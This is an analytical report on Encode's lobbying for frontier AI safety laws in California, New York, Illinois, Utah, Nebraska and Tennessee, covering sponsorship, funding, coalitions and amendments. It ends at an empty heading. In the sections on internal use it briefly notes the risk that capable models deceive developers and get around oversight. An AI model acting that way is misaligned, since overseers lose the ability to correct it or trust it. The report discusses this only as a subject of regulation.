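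Most of the article is about lobbying for AI safety bills in three Republican-controlled states, Nebraska, Utah and Tennessee. In each state, Encode and the Secure AI Project registered lobbyists before Republicans introduced the bill. In Nebraska, the two groups hired the same law firm within days of each other and together spent nearly $50,000 by mid-March. For comparison, Encode AI (2025) reported $50,000 in expenses in a federal lobbying filing the previous July. In Utah, Encode gave $10,000 to the campaign of state representative Doug Fiefia days before he introduced a bill it supported. It also commissioned a Utah poll and quoted the results in mass text messages to voters. In Tennessee, the two groups run a campaign called Tennesseans for AI Safety.

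Adam Billen replied that Encode is nonpartisan and works with policymakers of both parties at every level of government. A spokesman for the Secure AI Project said the group was proud to support legislators of both parties, and that public demand for AI rules probably explained why so many officials approached it.

The article makes a good case that the two groups coordinate their campaigns, but it doesn't show that any donor chose the bills. Hiring a lobbyist before a bill appears is normal, and the Examiner notes that Encode has promoted the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn as well as the Democrat Pete Buttigieg. The gift to Fiefia looks worse. He had probably decided on his bill before the money came, since bills take more than a few days to prepare, but Encode could more easily have defended a gift made after the session. The Tennessee campaign comes closest to a front in the ordinary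 sense, because its name doesn't reveal that organizations based in Washington and San Francisco run it. How plainly its texts and advertisements identify those organizations matters more than Omidyar's politics.

Charges of partisanship can make it harder for a dual-agenda group to speak about some AI ethics issues. The bills that prompted the article concern safety plans, but the most partisan-looking material in Encode's past comes from its work on AI ethics. InfluenceWatch, for example, picks out old blog posts with titles such as "ICE rigged its algorithms to keep immigrants in jail". An organization that needs Republican votes can talk about chatbots and children without much trouble, but its opponents can use its statements on discrimination and policing against it. This may have contributed to Encode's silence on those subjects, though its leaders have given other reasons for the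 changes in its work.

### Did the money change Encode's positions?

The known dates count against the simplest version of the charge. Encode Justice wrote its licensing letter with the Future of Life Institute in autumn 2023 and published *AI 2030* in May 2024. The institute posted its $250,000 grant in February 2025, and the Tallinn recommendation came later that year. The grants can't have caused a change that came before them. The donors more likely chose a group that already agreed with them.

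Earlier gifts could change this account, especially since Encode and the institute were already working together in 2023. Money can also change what an organization does without changing anyone's views. If one kind of work attracts $766,000 and another attracts nothing, the organization hires for the first and slowly stops doing the second. Encode's hiring since 2024 would fit that pattern. But both grants were for general support, so Encode could have spent them on fairness audits.

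Some donors did fund that kind of work. In 2023 the Omidyar Network approved $100,000 for the AI Now Institute and $150,000 for the Center for AI and Digital Policy. So a lack of interested funders does not fully explain why Encode turned away from work on discrimination, unless Encode asked such donors and they refused.

Grant applications would be the most useful evidence, because they would show what Encode promised each donor and when. If Encode proposed a project on hiring software and replaced it with one on frontier models after a funder objected, the charge that it is a front would be largely right. Losing a major donor's grant after a public disagreement with that donor would be strong evidence against the charge.

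### Did the charge cost it influence?

Newsom still signed SB 53, less than two months after the subpoenas arrived. The subpoenas made Encode better known. Revanur thought many people in the AI world first heard of the group through Calvin's thread, and she took the episode partly as a sign that powerful people were taking Encode's work seriously.

The harm is harder to see. Calvin called it the most stressful period of his professional life, and a staff of three had to answer lawyers while negotiating a bill. The harm to the Midas Project was more measurable. According to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, Johnston tried to buy legal insurance after his subpoena and every insurer turned him down, at least one of them because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. A small group without insurance may decide not to criticize a rich company again, and nobody outside the group would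 notice.

The effect of the partisan charge is even harder to judge. A bill's failure in a Republican state would prove little, because the Trump administration was pressing legislators there to drop such bills anyway. A statement from a legislator or aide that Encode lost a meeting or a vote because of its donors would be better evidence. Failing that, one could check whether Republicans became less willing to cosponsor Encode's bills after April 2026 than similar bills without its backing.

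## Sponsoring California's frontier model bills

Encode's best claim to have changed the law is in California, where it sponsored two bills on frontier models by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. Governor Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024, and signed the second, SB 53, on 29 September 2025.

### What a sponsor does in Sacramento

In Congress, a bill's sponsor is the member whose name is on it. In California, that legislator is called the author, and the sponsor is usually an outside group. The legislature's lawyers define a sponsor as someone who "developed a piece of legislation and advocates its passage" (Micheli 2024, *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills*). People at the Capitol use the word more loosely. A labour federation's representative told KQED that sponsors work closely with the author and run much of the public campaign.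 A taxpayers' group said "we take ownership", and one legislator's aide said that sponsors bring the idea.

Kroeger (2022), in *Groups as Lawmakers*, found that 40% of the bills introduced between 1993 and 2014 listed an outside sponsor, as did more than 60% of those that became law. The other 60% of bills therefore produced less than 40% of the laws, so a sponsored bill was more than twice as likely to pass as an unsponsored one.

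Kroeger still found a link between sponsorship and passage after comparing similar bills. But groups choose which bills to sponsor, and a good lobbyist may be better than a researcher at predicting which will pass. Sponsorship records are also incomplete. KQED's *Bills Sponsored in Sacramento by Outside Groups Usually Become Law* notes that naming a sponsor is voluntary, and a former assemblyman told the broadcaster that nobody wants to admit an outsider wrote the bill.

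One benefit of sponsoring a bill is time to speak at hearings. At a September 2025 hearing on SB 53, the committee allowed two supporters to testify for two minutes each, and sponsors took both places. In CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Adam Billen of Encode compares AI to unregulated social media and says the bill would hold companies to promises they had already made. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action talks about a public computing cluster. Other supporters, including Anthropic, could only state their names and positions.

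Sponsors also help explain and revise a bill's text, though public records rarely show this work. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) records one instance. An early version of the bill excluded any harm that would have been about as easy to cause without an advanced model. The committee's staff pointed out that this might exempt a robot that went on a stabbing spree, because its creator could just as easily have used a knife. Wiener and the sponsors replied that they had meant to exclude only information that people could easily find elsewhere. The committee then narrowed the exemption to match that intent, and SB 53 has a similar one.

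### What SB 1047 would have required

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, about ten times as many as any model had used at the time.

The bill was mainly about preventing "critical harms". These were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from serious crimes that a model committed on its own. It also covered other harms of similar severity. Developers would have had several duties:

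- Before training a model, they had to protect it from theft and misuse, write a safety protocol and make sure they could shut the model down.
- Before releasing it, they had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm and put reasonable safeguards in place. They could not release it if an unreasonable risk remained.
- They had to hire outside auditors to check that they were complying.

Companies that ran large computing clusters would have had to find out whether their customers meant to train such a model. The state's attorney general could have sued violators.

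The first versions of SB 1047 were stricter in one respect. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a developer had to decide before training whether it could rule out dangerous capabilities, and certify its answer under penalty of perjury. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to a later form of this rule, saying that developers had to know what a model would do before they could train it, but could only find out by training it. This was exaggerated, because a developer that could not certify its model could still train it under the bill's safeguards. But it was odd to ask for a judgement about a model that did not exist yet, and the Assembly committee removed the rule in June.

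### What each sponsor brought

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, was the sponsor most clearly focused on catastrophic risk. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill and relied largely on anonymous supporters, guessed that the fund had provided technical expertise. Nathan Calvin, then the fund's senior policy counsel and later Encode's general counsel, spoke for the fund on the bill.

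Encode Justice brought young people into the campaign and, toward the end, actors. Dean Ball, a critic of the bill who later advised the White House on AI, wrote that the group had recruited more than 100 members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. He complained that these actors knew little about catastrophic risk and that some even dismissed it. Even if he was right, their recruitment shows what a group that works on both ethics and catastrophic risk could add. Actors who feared that AI would copy their voices had a reason to talk to an organization that worked on deepfakes.

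Economic Security California Action, an economic-justice group, contributed CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster, to the bill. Astral Codex Ten tentatively reported that somebody had made a deal to combine the policies the group wanted with those AI safety advocates wanted. No public document describes such a deal, but the bill's contents are consistent with one.

### Why economic-justice advocates wanted CalCompute

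CalCompute, the public computing cluster proposed in SB 1047, gave economic-justice advocates a reason to support the bill even if they had no view on whether AI could cause human extinction. When Wiener introduced the bill, Economic Security California Action (2024) argued that the cluster would let people with good ideas in science or medicine build AI to serve the public rather than "to achieve market dominance".

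At the 2025 hearing, Olle said Stanford had about 300 of the specialized chips needed to develop large models, while Microsoft had 1.8 million, about 6,000 times as many. Microsoft rents computing power to many customers, so the comparison exaggerates the gap between the university's researchers and the company's, but the gap is still very large.

The group remained interested in the cluster after Newsom vetoed the first bill. In January 2025, CalMatters (2025) published a commentary by the group's affiliate, the Economic Security Project, arguing that the proposal deserved continued attention. When Newsom signed SB 53, the Economic Security Project (2025) mentioned CalCompute before the rules on AI safety.

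CalCompute was also the easiest part of the bills to support. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, called it "the one piece that we should all agree on". SB 53 creates a group of 14 people to plan the cluster, including three from labour organizations and three from public-interest groups, which may include ethicists and consumer advocates. The bill requires a plan by January 2027, but only if the legislature funds the planning, and it provides no money for the cluster itself. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* called the idea uncontroversial but probably unfeasible.

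Economic Security California Action was also working on present harms from software. According to its *Statement from Teri Olle on Proposals to Democratize AI* (2025), Olle was due to testify in April 2025 for AB 325, a bill against software that companies use to inflate the price of essentials such as housing. Because the group also sponsored two frontier model bills, it meets the test on bills for a dual-agenda group, though its staffing and budget could still suggest otherwise.

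### The veto and the working group

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 49 votes to 15. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be equally dangerous. He also objected that it did not account for how people used a system, such as whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do.

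Astral Codex Ten dismissed the first objection, saying that nobody opposed the bill for regulating too few models. That is largely true of the companies and investors who lobbied against it. But the second objection resembles a view that many AI ethics advocates hold, that a system's danger depends on where an institution uses it. Newsom could have addressed their concern by signing a discrimination law alongside SB 1047, but AB 2930, the bill that came closest, never reached him.

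Supporters suspected that donors mattered more than either argument. Astral Codex Ten named the investor Ron Conway, who had helped Newsom survive a recall campaign and reportedly lobbied against SB 1047. The suspicion is plausible, but Conway's reported lobbying doesn't show that donors caused Newsom's veto.

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced a group of experts to advise him on frontier models. The bill's supporters expected little from the group because one of its three leaders, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, had publicly opposed SB 1047. But the group's final report, which Bengio reviewed and Raji helped to write, came out in June 2025 and recommended much of what Newsom had vetoed. Transformer noted that the report did not seriously discuss developers' legal liability, which it considered a large omission.

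### How SB 53 began

SB 53 was originally a much smaller bill that protected whistleblowers and set up the CalCompute plan, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)*. The Senate passed this version 37 to 0. Wiener added rules on safety plans only after the experts published their final report. Encode (2025) announced these amendments on 9 July, about a week after Congress dropped a proposed ban on state AI laws.

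Encode and Economic Security California Action remained sponsors, but the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which does not appear on the September list of supporters. Calvin, who had moved from the fund to Encode, continued to work on the subject there.

Under the final law, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and must summarize its risk assessments when it releases a new model. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Smaller frontier developers have lighter disclosure duties. All frontier developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

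SB 53, which became law, requires developers to explain how they decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and to do what they said they would do. SB 1047, which was vetoed, focused on whether the model itself was safe enough.

### What the sponsors gave up

Wiener narrowed SB 53 again in the first week of September 2025, a month after OpenAI subpoenaed Encode. The table draws on *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, from the San Francisco Public Press.

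| Provision | SB 1047 as vetoed | SB 53 before the September cuts | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish and follow a safety plan | Publish and follow a safety plan |
| Independent audits | Required | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat offence | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
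| Whistleblower cover | Employees, contractors, advisers and board members | Employees and contractors | Employees who manage safety risks |
| Revenue that triggers the full duties | None, but the model had to cost over $100 million | $100 million | $500 million |

Losing the audits probably weakened the bill most. The experts' report had emphasized independent evaluation, and Wiener and Encode had promoted the bill as "trust but verify". Without auditors, the state will mostly depend on companies or their employees to disclose that a safety plan has been broken. The smaller penalty makes this worse, because $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, and far less for the largest developers.

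The cuts to whistleblower protection also matter because the law now relies heavily on insiders. AI companies often have more contractors than employees. Outside experts who test models for dangerous behaviour and most ordinary staff lost their protection.

Sunny Gandhi, now one of Encode's two executive directors, defended the narrower version. He told the Public Press that if the law protected too many people, more of them might use it unfairly against companies, and that Encode took seriously the laboratories' wish to keep their trade secrets. This argument is weak because the law protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, and the state need not release those reports to the public. This part of the bill would not have covered a contractor who emailed a newspaper anyway.

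Two of the bill's supporters regretted the change. The Signals Network, which represents technology whistleblowers, said the change threatened transparency. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said that if this were the only AI safety law California ever passed, it would be "nowhere near good enough". Both groups are outside the catastrophic-risk camp. Their complaints run opposite to the usual worry about dilution, because a privacy group wanted a stronger bill than the one the sponsor defended.

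SB 53 protects employees in covered jobs who report a danger before any harm has happened, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can also report that the company has broken the law's disclosure rules. The Public Press therefore exaggerated a little in reporting that the law mostly protects people after harm has happened. The gap is in dangers that fall short of a catastrophe. Someone who thinks a model may soon kill five people has no clear protection under SB 53 unless the company has also broken its own plan or another of the law's rules.

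Nobody has publicly explained who asked for each cut. Wiener told the Public Press that he couldn't recall the details, and his staff did not answer its questions. One of those staff members, legislative director Severiano Christian, now runs Encode's California policy. The Senate Rules Committee released letters to other committees but no direct communications with Wiener's office.

Encode's Billen testified that the last amendments came out of negotiations with the governor's administration and others. Encode also told CalMatters, for its article *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, that the governor's office had helped shape them. Encode evidently had useful access to what the governor wanted, but that doesn't show how much it influenced the amendments.

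### The rules on internal use

One surviving rule concerns models that a company uses internally, often before the public knows they exist. The expert group had warned that capable systems might learn to deceive their developers and get around oversight. If they did, the danger would start inside the company, before rules that covered only released models applied.

Before the September cuts, SB 53 would have required developers to publish their assessments of these risks. Large developers now send confidential summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services instead, normally every three months. Their published safety plans must also explain how they manage the risk that a model evades oversight during internal use. Trade groups objected even to the confidential reports, saying they were too frequent and that criminals or foreign governments might steal them.

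Keeping this rule in the bill was important because the industry had reason to want it gone, but the public record doesn't show who defended it. Encode is an obvious candidate, since it sponsored the bill and its staff worry about loss of control. Its website says more generally that it "formally sponsored and helped pass" SB 53. Drafts with the sponsors' comments, or notes from the talks with the governor's office, could show whether Encode deserves credit for this part.

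### Who supported SB 53

The September 2025 committee analysis has 56 entries under "Support". Three of them (Encode, Encode AI Corporation and Encode Justice) are the same organization, so the table sorts 54 organizations by their main interest.

| Main interest | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | 14 | Future of Life Institute, Redwood Research, Secure AI Project |
| Children, girls and young people | 12 | Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction, Rights4Girls |
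| Companies and investors | 7 | Anthropic, Elicit, Scorecard |
| Technology accountability and economic justice | 6 | TechEquity Action, Economic Security California Action, The Signals Network |
| Privacy | 3 | Oakland Privacy, Public Interest Privacy Center, Center for Digital Democracy |
| Labour | 3 | California Federation of Labor Unions, SEIU California, the state's iron workers |
| Universities and academic laboratories | 2 | University of California, the Brandes Lab at New York University |
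| Both agendas | 1 | Encode |
| Other or unclear | 6 | Indivisible, AI for Animals, InnovateEDU |

Some of these placements are debatable. The Center for Human-Compatible AI is part of a university but works on keeping control of AI, so it is listed under catastrophic risk. The Center for Digital Democracy could be listed under children as easily as under privacy. Still, moving a few names would not change the main result. Groups focused on catastrophic risk made up only about a quarter of the supporters, and groups for children and young people were nearly as numerous.

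In June 2024, the same committee listed 39 supporters of SB 1047, including many AI safety organizations, startups and investors, but only one union and no group devoted to child safety or privacy. EFF and Oakland Privacy would support the bill only if Wiener amended it. More allies joined that summer, including the actors, so the June list understates the final coalition. Even so, by a year later the second bill had gained the support of a group of child-safety organizations.

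SB 53 does very little for children. At the September hearing, a Republican member asked Wiener what disasters he had in mind. Wiener mentioned chatbots that had encouraged children to kill themselves, but admitted that such a case "may or may not fall into the definitions in this bill". The bill's threshold is more than 50 people in a single incident, so one child's death would not meet it.

So these groups must have had other reasons. In Encode's July announcement, Bruce Reed of Common Sense Media called the bill a "smart, targeted step forward" on safety, security and transparency. Other groups may have wanted California to show that it could regulate AI companies at all. Encode had also spent the early summer gathering signatures against the federal ban on state AI laws, on letters that it said represented more than 150 organizations and 850 concerned parents. Encode could easily have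 asked some of them to help with SB 53, and this is probably how its work on both agendas helped the bill most. A list of supporters can't confirm this because it doesn't show who recruited whom.

Many of the best-known ethics and civil liberties organizations are not on the list, including the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, Data & Society, EPIC, the ACLU and EFF. None of them appears among the opponents either. EFF worked on other California bills that year, including one that requires police to disclose when AI has written a report. TechEquity Action, which had backed the failed discrimination bill in 2024, comes closest on the list to focusing on algorithmic discrimination.

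The list omits the Omidyar Network, whose lobbyist spoke in favour of SB 53 on the day of the hearing. It still includes Oakland Privacy, although the final text disappointed that group.

### Had the political mood already changed?

Encode sponsored both bills, and Wiener and Economic Security California Action also backed both. Newsom signed only the second, so their support can't by itself explain why it became law. Something else must have changed between the two bills, possibly politicians' growing willingness to regulate AI.

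Transformer suggested that Newsom, a possible presidential candidate, might gain from standing up to technology companies, since polls found that most Democrats in the state did not trust AI developers to regulate themselves. Anthropic backed SB 53 outright, and other large developers were quieter than they had been in 2024. By early September, Dean Ball put the chance that Newsom would sign the bill at about 75%.

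Californians already supported SB 1047 when Newsom vetoed it, so public support doesn't explain why he rejected that bill and signed the other. According to Astral Codex Ten, supporters and opponents of SB 1047 worked together on a fairly worded poll, which found 62% in favour of the bill and 25% against.

Lawmakers elsewhere were not rushing to regulate frontier models either. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, found that only a dozen of that year's 1,102 AI bills were AI safety bills, spread across nine states, compared with 33 broad consumer protection bills and 320 on deepfakes. In California, lobbyists weakened or stopped many AI measures. CalMatters (2025) reported that a bill banning harmful chatbot conversations with children failed, while a milder one about suicidal users became law. Newsom signed one of six bills on algorithmic pricing. If the mood had shifted strongly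 toward regulation, more of these bills should have survived intact.

The pattern fits a simpler explanation, that the weaker version of a bill usually won. SB 53 had no duty to prevent harm, no audits and a small penalty. Most of the companies it covered already published something like the documents it required. The lists of opponents shrank accordingly, from 21 organizations in June 2024 to nine in September 2025, and four of the nine offered to drop their opposition if Wiener made further changes. Newsom could also support the bill at less political risk because it followed recommendations he had commissioned.

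Encode probably helped pass the law by helping to keep the effort going after the veto, widening the coalition and accepting a law that Newsom would sign. It is much less certain that the law needed Encode's help to pass, since Wiener was determined to try again and two other organizations were also sponsoring the bill.

### Did the vetoed bill prepare the law?

Supporters of SB 1047 can argue that its defeat was useful, and their argument is better documented than most claims about political influence. Newsom set up the expert group in response to the bill, the group's report supplied the main provisions of SB 53, and Wiener kept the computing threshold and CalCompute from his earlier text. Without SB 1047, Wiener would probably have had no expert report to turn into law in 2025.

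Both sides also learned from the fight over SB 1047 what the other would accept. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic said it had considered the lessons of SB 1047 and preferred disclosure to the earlier bill's "prescriptive technical mandates". After the veto, Ball had urged AI safety advocates to break the bill into smaller pieces, such as whistleblower protection or transparency. He also warned them against joining unions and anti-misinformation campaigners in a much broader push against AI. The sponsors roughly followed his advice about smaller bills. SB 53 began with whistleblower protection and stayed narrow, though unions and child-safety groups still supported it.

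Revanur's doubt about SB 1047 supports the opposite view. If the bill asked for too much too soon, a modest transparency bill in 2024 might have passed a year before SB 53 and perhaps kept its audits. It would also have given the industry less reason to organize. But SB 53 may have seemed modest to Newsom and the companies only because they remembered SB 1047. The order of events favours the view that the veto helped, at least with transparency, though this can't be tested.

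California's SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's central rule, which would have barred developers from releasing a model while an unreasonable risk of mass casualties remained. A company can therefore comply with SB 53 by publishing a poor safety plan and following it. California also dropped SB 1047's audit requirement, but Illinois has since required audits.

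## Safety bills in New York, Illinois and Republican-led states

As a formal sponsor, Encode could join the negotiations over California's bills. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that groups usually don't get that role in other states. There they have to influence the negotiators by hiring lobbyists, testifying, paying for polls and finding allies whom legislators trust. Their influence is harder to trace as a result, because a hearing record may show who testified for a bill but seldom who suggested a clause.

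New York and Illinois, where Democrats hold power, passed laws that covered only catastrophic risk. In Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee, Encode and the Secure AI Project backed Republican bills that covered both catastrophic risk and child protection, but none of the three became law.

### How New York's RAISE Act changed

State senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the original act required developers to adopt safety protocols before releasing a model and to give them to the authorities.

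A New York governor can sign a bill in return for legislators' promise to pass agreed changes later, called chapter amendments. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to replace the whole text of the RAISE Act with California's SB 53 or veto the bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Her opening proposal copied SB 53 almost word for word, and legislators at first refused it, City & State New York (2025) reported. Technology lobbyists had argued that companies needed uniform state laws.

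Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, after a compromise. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that legislators won stronger rules on reporting serious safety incidents. The maximum penalties fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the state will set up a new oversight office, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. Hochul signed the agreed amendments in March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended law as close to California's in many respects.

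Qureshi was partly right to worry that California's law, SB 53, would set a low bar for other states. In New York, Hochul and the lobbyists used it to weaken a stronger bill. Revanur thinks the law made Encode's job there easier. Both can be true, because once one governor had signed such a law, it was easier to pass a similar one but harder to pass a stronger one.

Encode says it helped pass the RAISE Act, but it is unclear what the group contributed to the text. Revanur credited the leadership of Bores and Gounardes. Bores said the final negotiations were among himself, Gounardes and Hochul. Drafts with outside comments, or a legislator's account of where particular clauses came from, would be better evidence of Encode's role.

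### The super PAC that opposed Alex Bores

Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by AI investors and companies, also became involved. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't give money directly to candidates. Qureshi said in late May 2026 that Leading the Future had raised $125 million for that year's midterm elections. Bores was running for Congress, and Revanur said the PAC was giving him "a really hard time". The $125 million was for races nationwide, so it doesn't show how much the PAC spent against Bores.

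Revanur doubted that the money would work. She said political spending works best when it amplifies an existing public mood or when voters aren't paying attention. Her example was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC whose candidates won about 90% of their races in 2024. Josh Vlasto, who runs Leading the Future, had advised Fairshake. Revanur thought the same approach would fail with AI because voters increasingly want rules for it. She added that some candidates had become better known and raised more money because the fund attacked them.

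This argument is plausible, though a 90% success rate can also come from backing candidates who were likely to win anyway. Revanur spoke more than five months before the November elections, and an advocate has good reason to tell legislators that such funds are a "paper tiger". The fund could also succeed without defeating anyone, if what happened to Bores discouraged other legislators from introducing similar bills.

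The Illinois House unanimously passed a frontier model bill that spring, which is some evidence against that kind of deterrence. But OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, so voting for it was less risky than sponsoring the RAISE Act had been.

### Illinois requires annual audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026. Only five senators, all Republicans, had voted against it, as Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. The law applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish plans for managing catastrophic risk and report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

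The law also requires developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls this requirement a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. The sponsors of California's law had given up third-party audits a year earlier.

TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. OpenAI had opposed an audit requirement during the fight over SB 53, according to Qureshi, but supported this bill. OpenAI representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told a state Senate committee that the federal government was still best placed to lead on frontier safety, but that matching laws in Illinois, California and New York could set a national direction. A company that expects several state laws has an interest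 in making them similar. That interest may have contributed to OpenAI's change, along with the employee pressure that Revanur credited.

The audits give Illinois an independent check, which California lacks, on whether companies follow their own safety plans. But Scott Wisor, the Secure AI Project's policy director, told Dougherty that a developer could do everything its plan promised, pass the audit and still release something risky. He wanted outside evaluators to judge the models themselves. Americans for Responsible Innovation had made a similar complaint about SB 53.

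Dougherty describes Wisor as one of the advocates who helped shape the bill, so there is evidence from outside the Secure AI Project that it played a part. The evidence for Encode's part is weaker. Encode lists the law among its wins, and Revanur referred to "our job" in Illinois without saying what Encode had done there.

### Child protection and catastrophic risk in one bill

The Republican bills combined the two agendas more directly than any of the laws above. Each required companies to publish safety plans, report incidents and summarize their risk assessments before releasing new models. The table compares the duties in the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), the Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1083* (2026) and LegiList's *HB 1898* (2026), which summarizes the Tennessee bill before lawmakers cut it.

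| Bill | Who had to plan for catastrophic risk | Who had to plan for children's safety | Maximum penalty per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 286 | Frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue | The same developers, if they ran a chatbot that minors were likely to use and that had at least 1 million monthly users | $1 million, then $3 million, for either kind |
| Nebraska LB 1083 | Large frontier developers | Chatbot providers with at least 10 million monthly US users | $1 million for developers, $50,000 for chatbot providers |
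| Tennessee HB 1898 | Frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue | Providers with at least $25 million in annual revenue and a chatbot with 1 million monthly users that minors were likely to use | $1 million, then $3 million, for developers; $50,000 for chatbot providers |

Utah's bill defined a catastrophe much as SB 53 does, but its rules for children had a far lower threshold. They covered any chatbot behaviour toward a minor that, if a person did it, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, injury or severe emotional distress. Unlike SB 53, the bill could cover a chatbot that encouraged one child's suicide.

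Both plans would have had to explain how the company assessed and reduced risks, used outside evaluators and responded to incidents. The catastrophic-risk plan would also have had to cover the theft of unreleased models, the decision to release a model and the risk that a model used inside the company might get around oversight. Developers would have sent the state a summary of those internal risks every three months.

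Under Utah's approach, a company that ran a popular companion chatbot on somebody else's model would have had no duty to write a child protection plan, because the duty fell only on large frontier developers. Nebraska and Tennessee avoided this gap by regulating chatbot providers separately. The $50,000 fine for those providers would have been 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest one covered in Tennessee, the same share as the first fine for the smallest developer covered. It would hardly matter to a large company with a popular chatbot.

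The three bills required companies to disclose their own plans but did not specify how safe a model had to be. This made it easy to cover both harms in one statute, since legislators could use nearly the same wording for each. Safety standards would have had to be different for bioweapons and for conversations with teenagers.

### Polls, lobbyists and local allies

The Secure AI Project and Encode hired lobbyists in all three states and apparently shared a law firm in Tennessee and in Nebraska, according to the Washington Examiner. In Utah, Encode also donated to Fiefia's campaign and texted voters. TechBuzz News (2026) reported that the Secure AI Project "helped shape the legislation" there.

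The two groups' Utah poll found that more than 90% of voters supported every component of the bill, according to Deseret News (2026). It also found that 78% wanted legislators to prioritize AI safety bills. Advocates tend to describe their proposals favorably in polls they pay for. Even so, such strong support for every component suggests that the popularity of the rules on catastrophic risk did not depend much on the rules on children.

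Encode's public argument in Utah was almost entirely about families. In Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, Adam Billen mentioned social media, families that had suffered AI-driven tragedies and the need to protect children. He did not mention weapons or loss of control, although much of the bill was about them. His emphasis fits the finding by Trippenbach and colleagues that messages about children persuade people better than messages about extinction. The bill's text was public, but a voter who heard only Billen's description would have learned little about the parts on weapons and loss of control.

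At the Nebraska hearing on 9 February 2026, the coalition testifying for the bill included Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, the attorney general's office, Mothers Against Media Addiction, the Nebraska Family Alliance and the Nebraska Catholic Conference. Nobody testified against the bill. Encode had hired lobbyists in the state but is not on the list of witnesses.

### What became of the three bills

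The Utah bill passed committee unanimously before the White House intervened. In a letter of 12 February, the White House told the state Senate's Republican majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). President Trump's December order on state AI laws had hinted at an exemption for child safety, but, as the law firm Mintz (2026) noted, the White House opposed this bill despite its rules for children. Bereaved parents wrote to defend the bill and criticized the White House for offering no specific objections or amendments, News From The States reported. The bill had not become law when the session ended.

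A Nebraska committee voted 7 to 0 to advance LB 1083, but only after replacing its entire text with another senator's chatbot bill. The replacement would have required chatbot companies to put users' wellbeing ahead of profit, barred minors from chatbots with human-like features and let parents sue. It contained nothing on catastrophic risk. It would also have required age verification, which raises the free-speech concerns that Encode says it checks for in its partners' bills.

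The legislature shelved even this version on 17 April (LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026)). It had already voted 49 to 0 for a bill that contained another chatbot safety measure and also protected farmers' data. The governor approved that bill on 14 April (Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026)).

Tennessee's lawmakers cut their bill in a similar way. According to LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026), three House committees had approved the version covering both harms, by votes of 7 to 0, 20 to 0 and 11 to 0. On 16 April the House voted 92 to 1 for an amendment that kept only the child safety plan and related rules, then passed the bill 94 to 0. The State of Tennessee's *Tracked and Passed Legislation* (2026) shows that a Senate committee had adopted the same amendment. But the Senate had sent its version back to committee the day before the House vote, and the bill went no further.

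The White House seems to have influenced the cut. Doris told a state advisory council that the White House had reviewed the bill and that the text included its feedback (StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback*). An AI-written hearing summary, Citizen Portal's *Committee narrows AI bill to child‑safety reporting and transparency; advances to calendar* (2026), reports that the Senate author also attributed the narrower scope to the White House. Doris argued that the bill qualified for the federal exemption for child safety. NetChoice, an industry group, replied that even the rules for children did not qualify, because they applied only to AI companies and the exemption was for general laws.

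### Did joining the agendas win votes?

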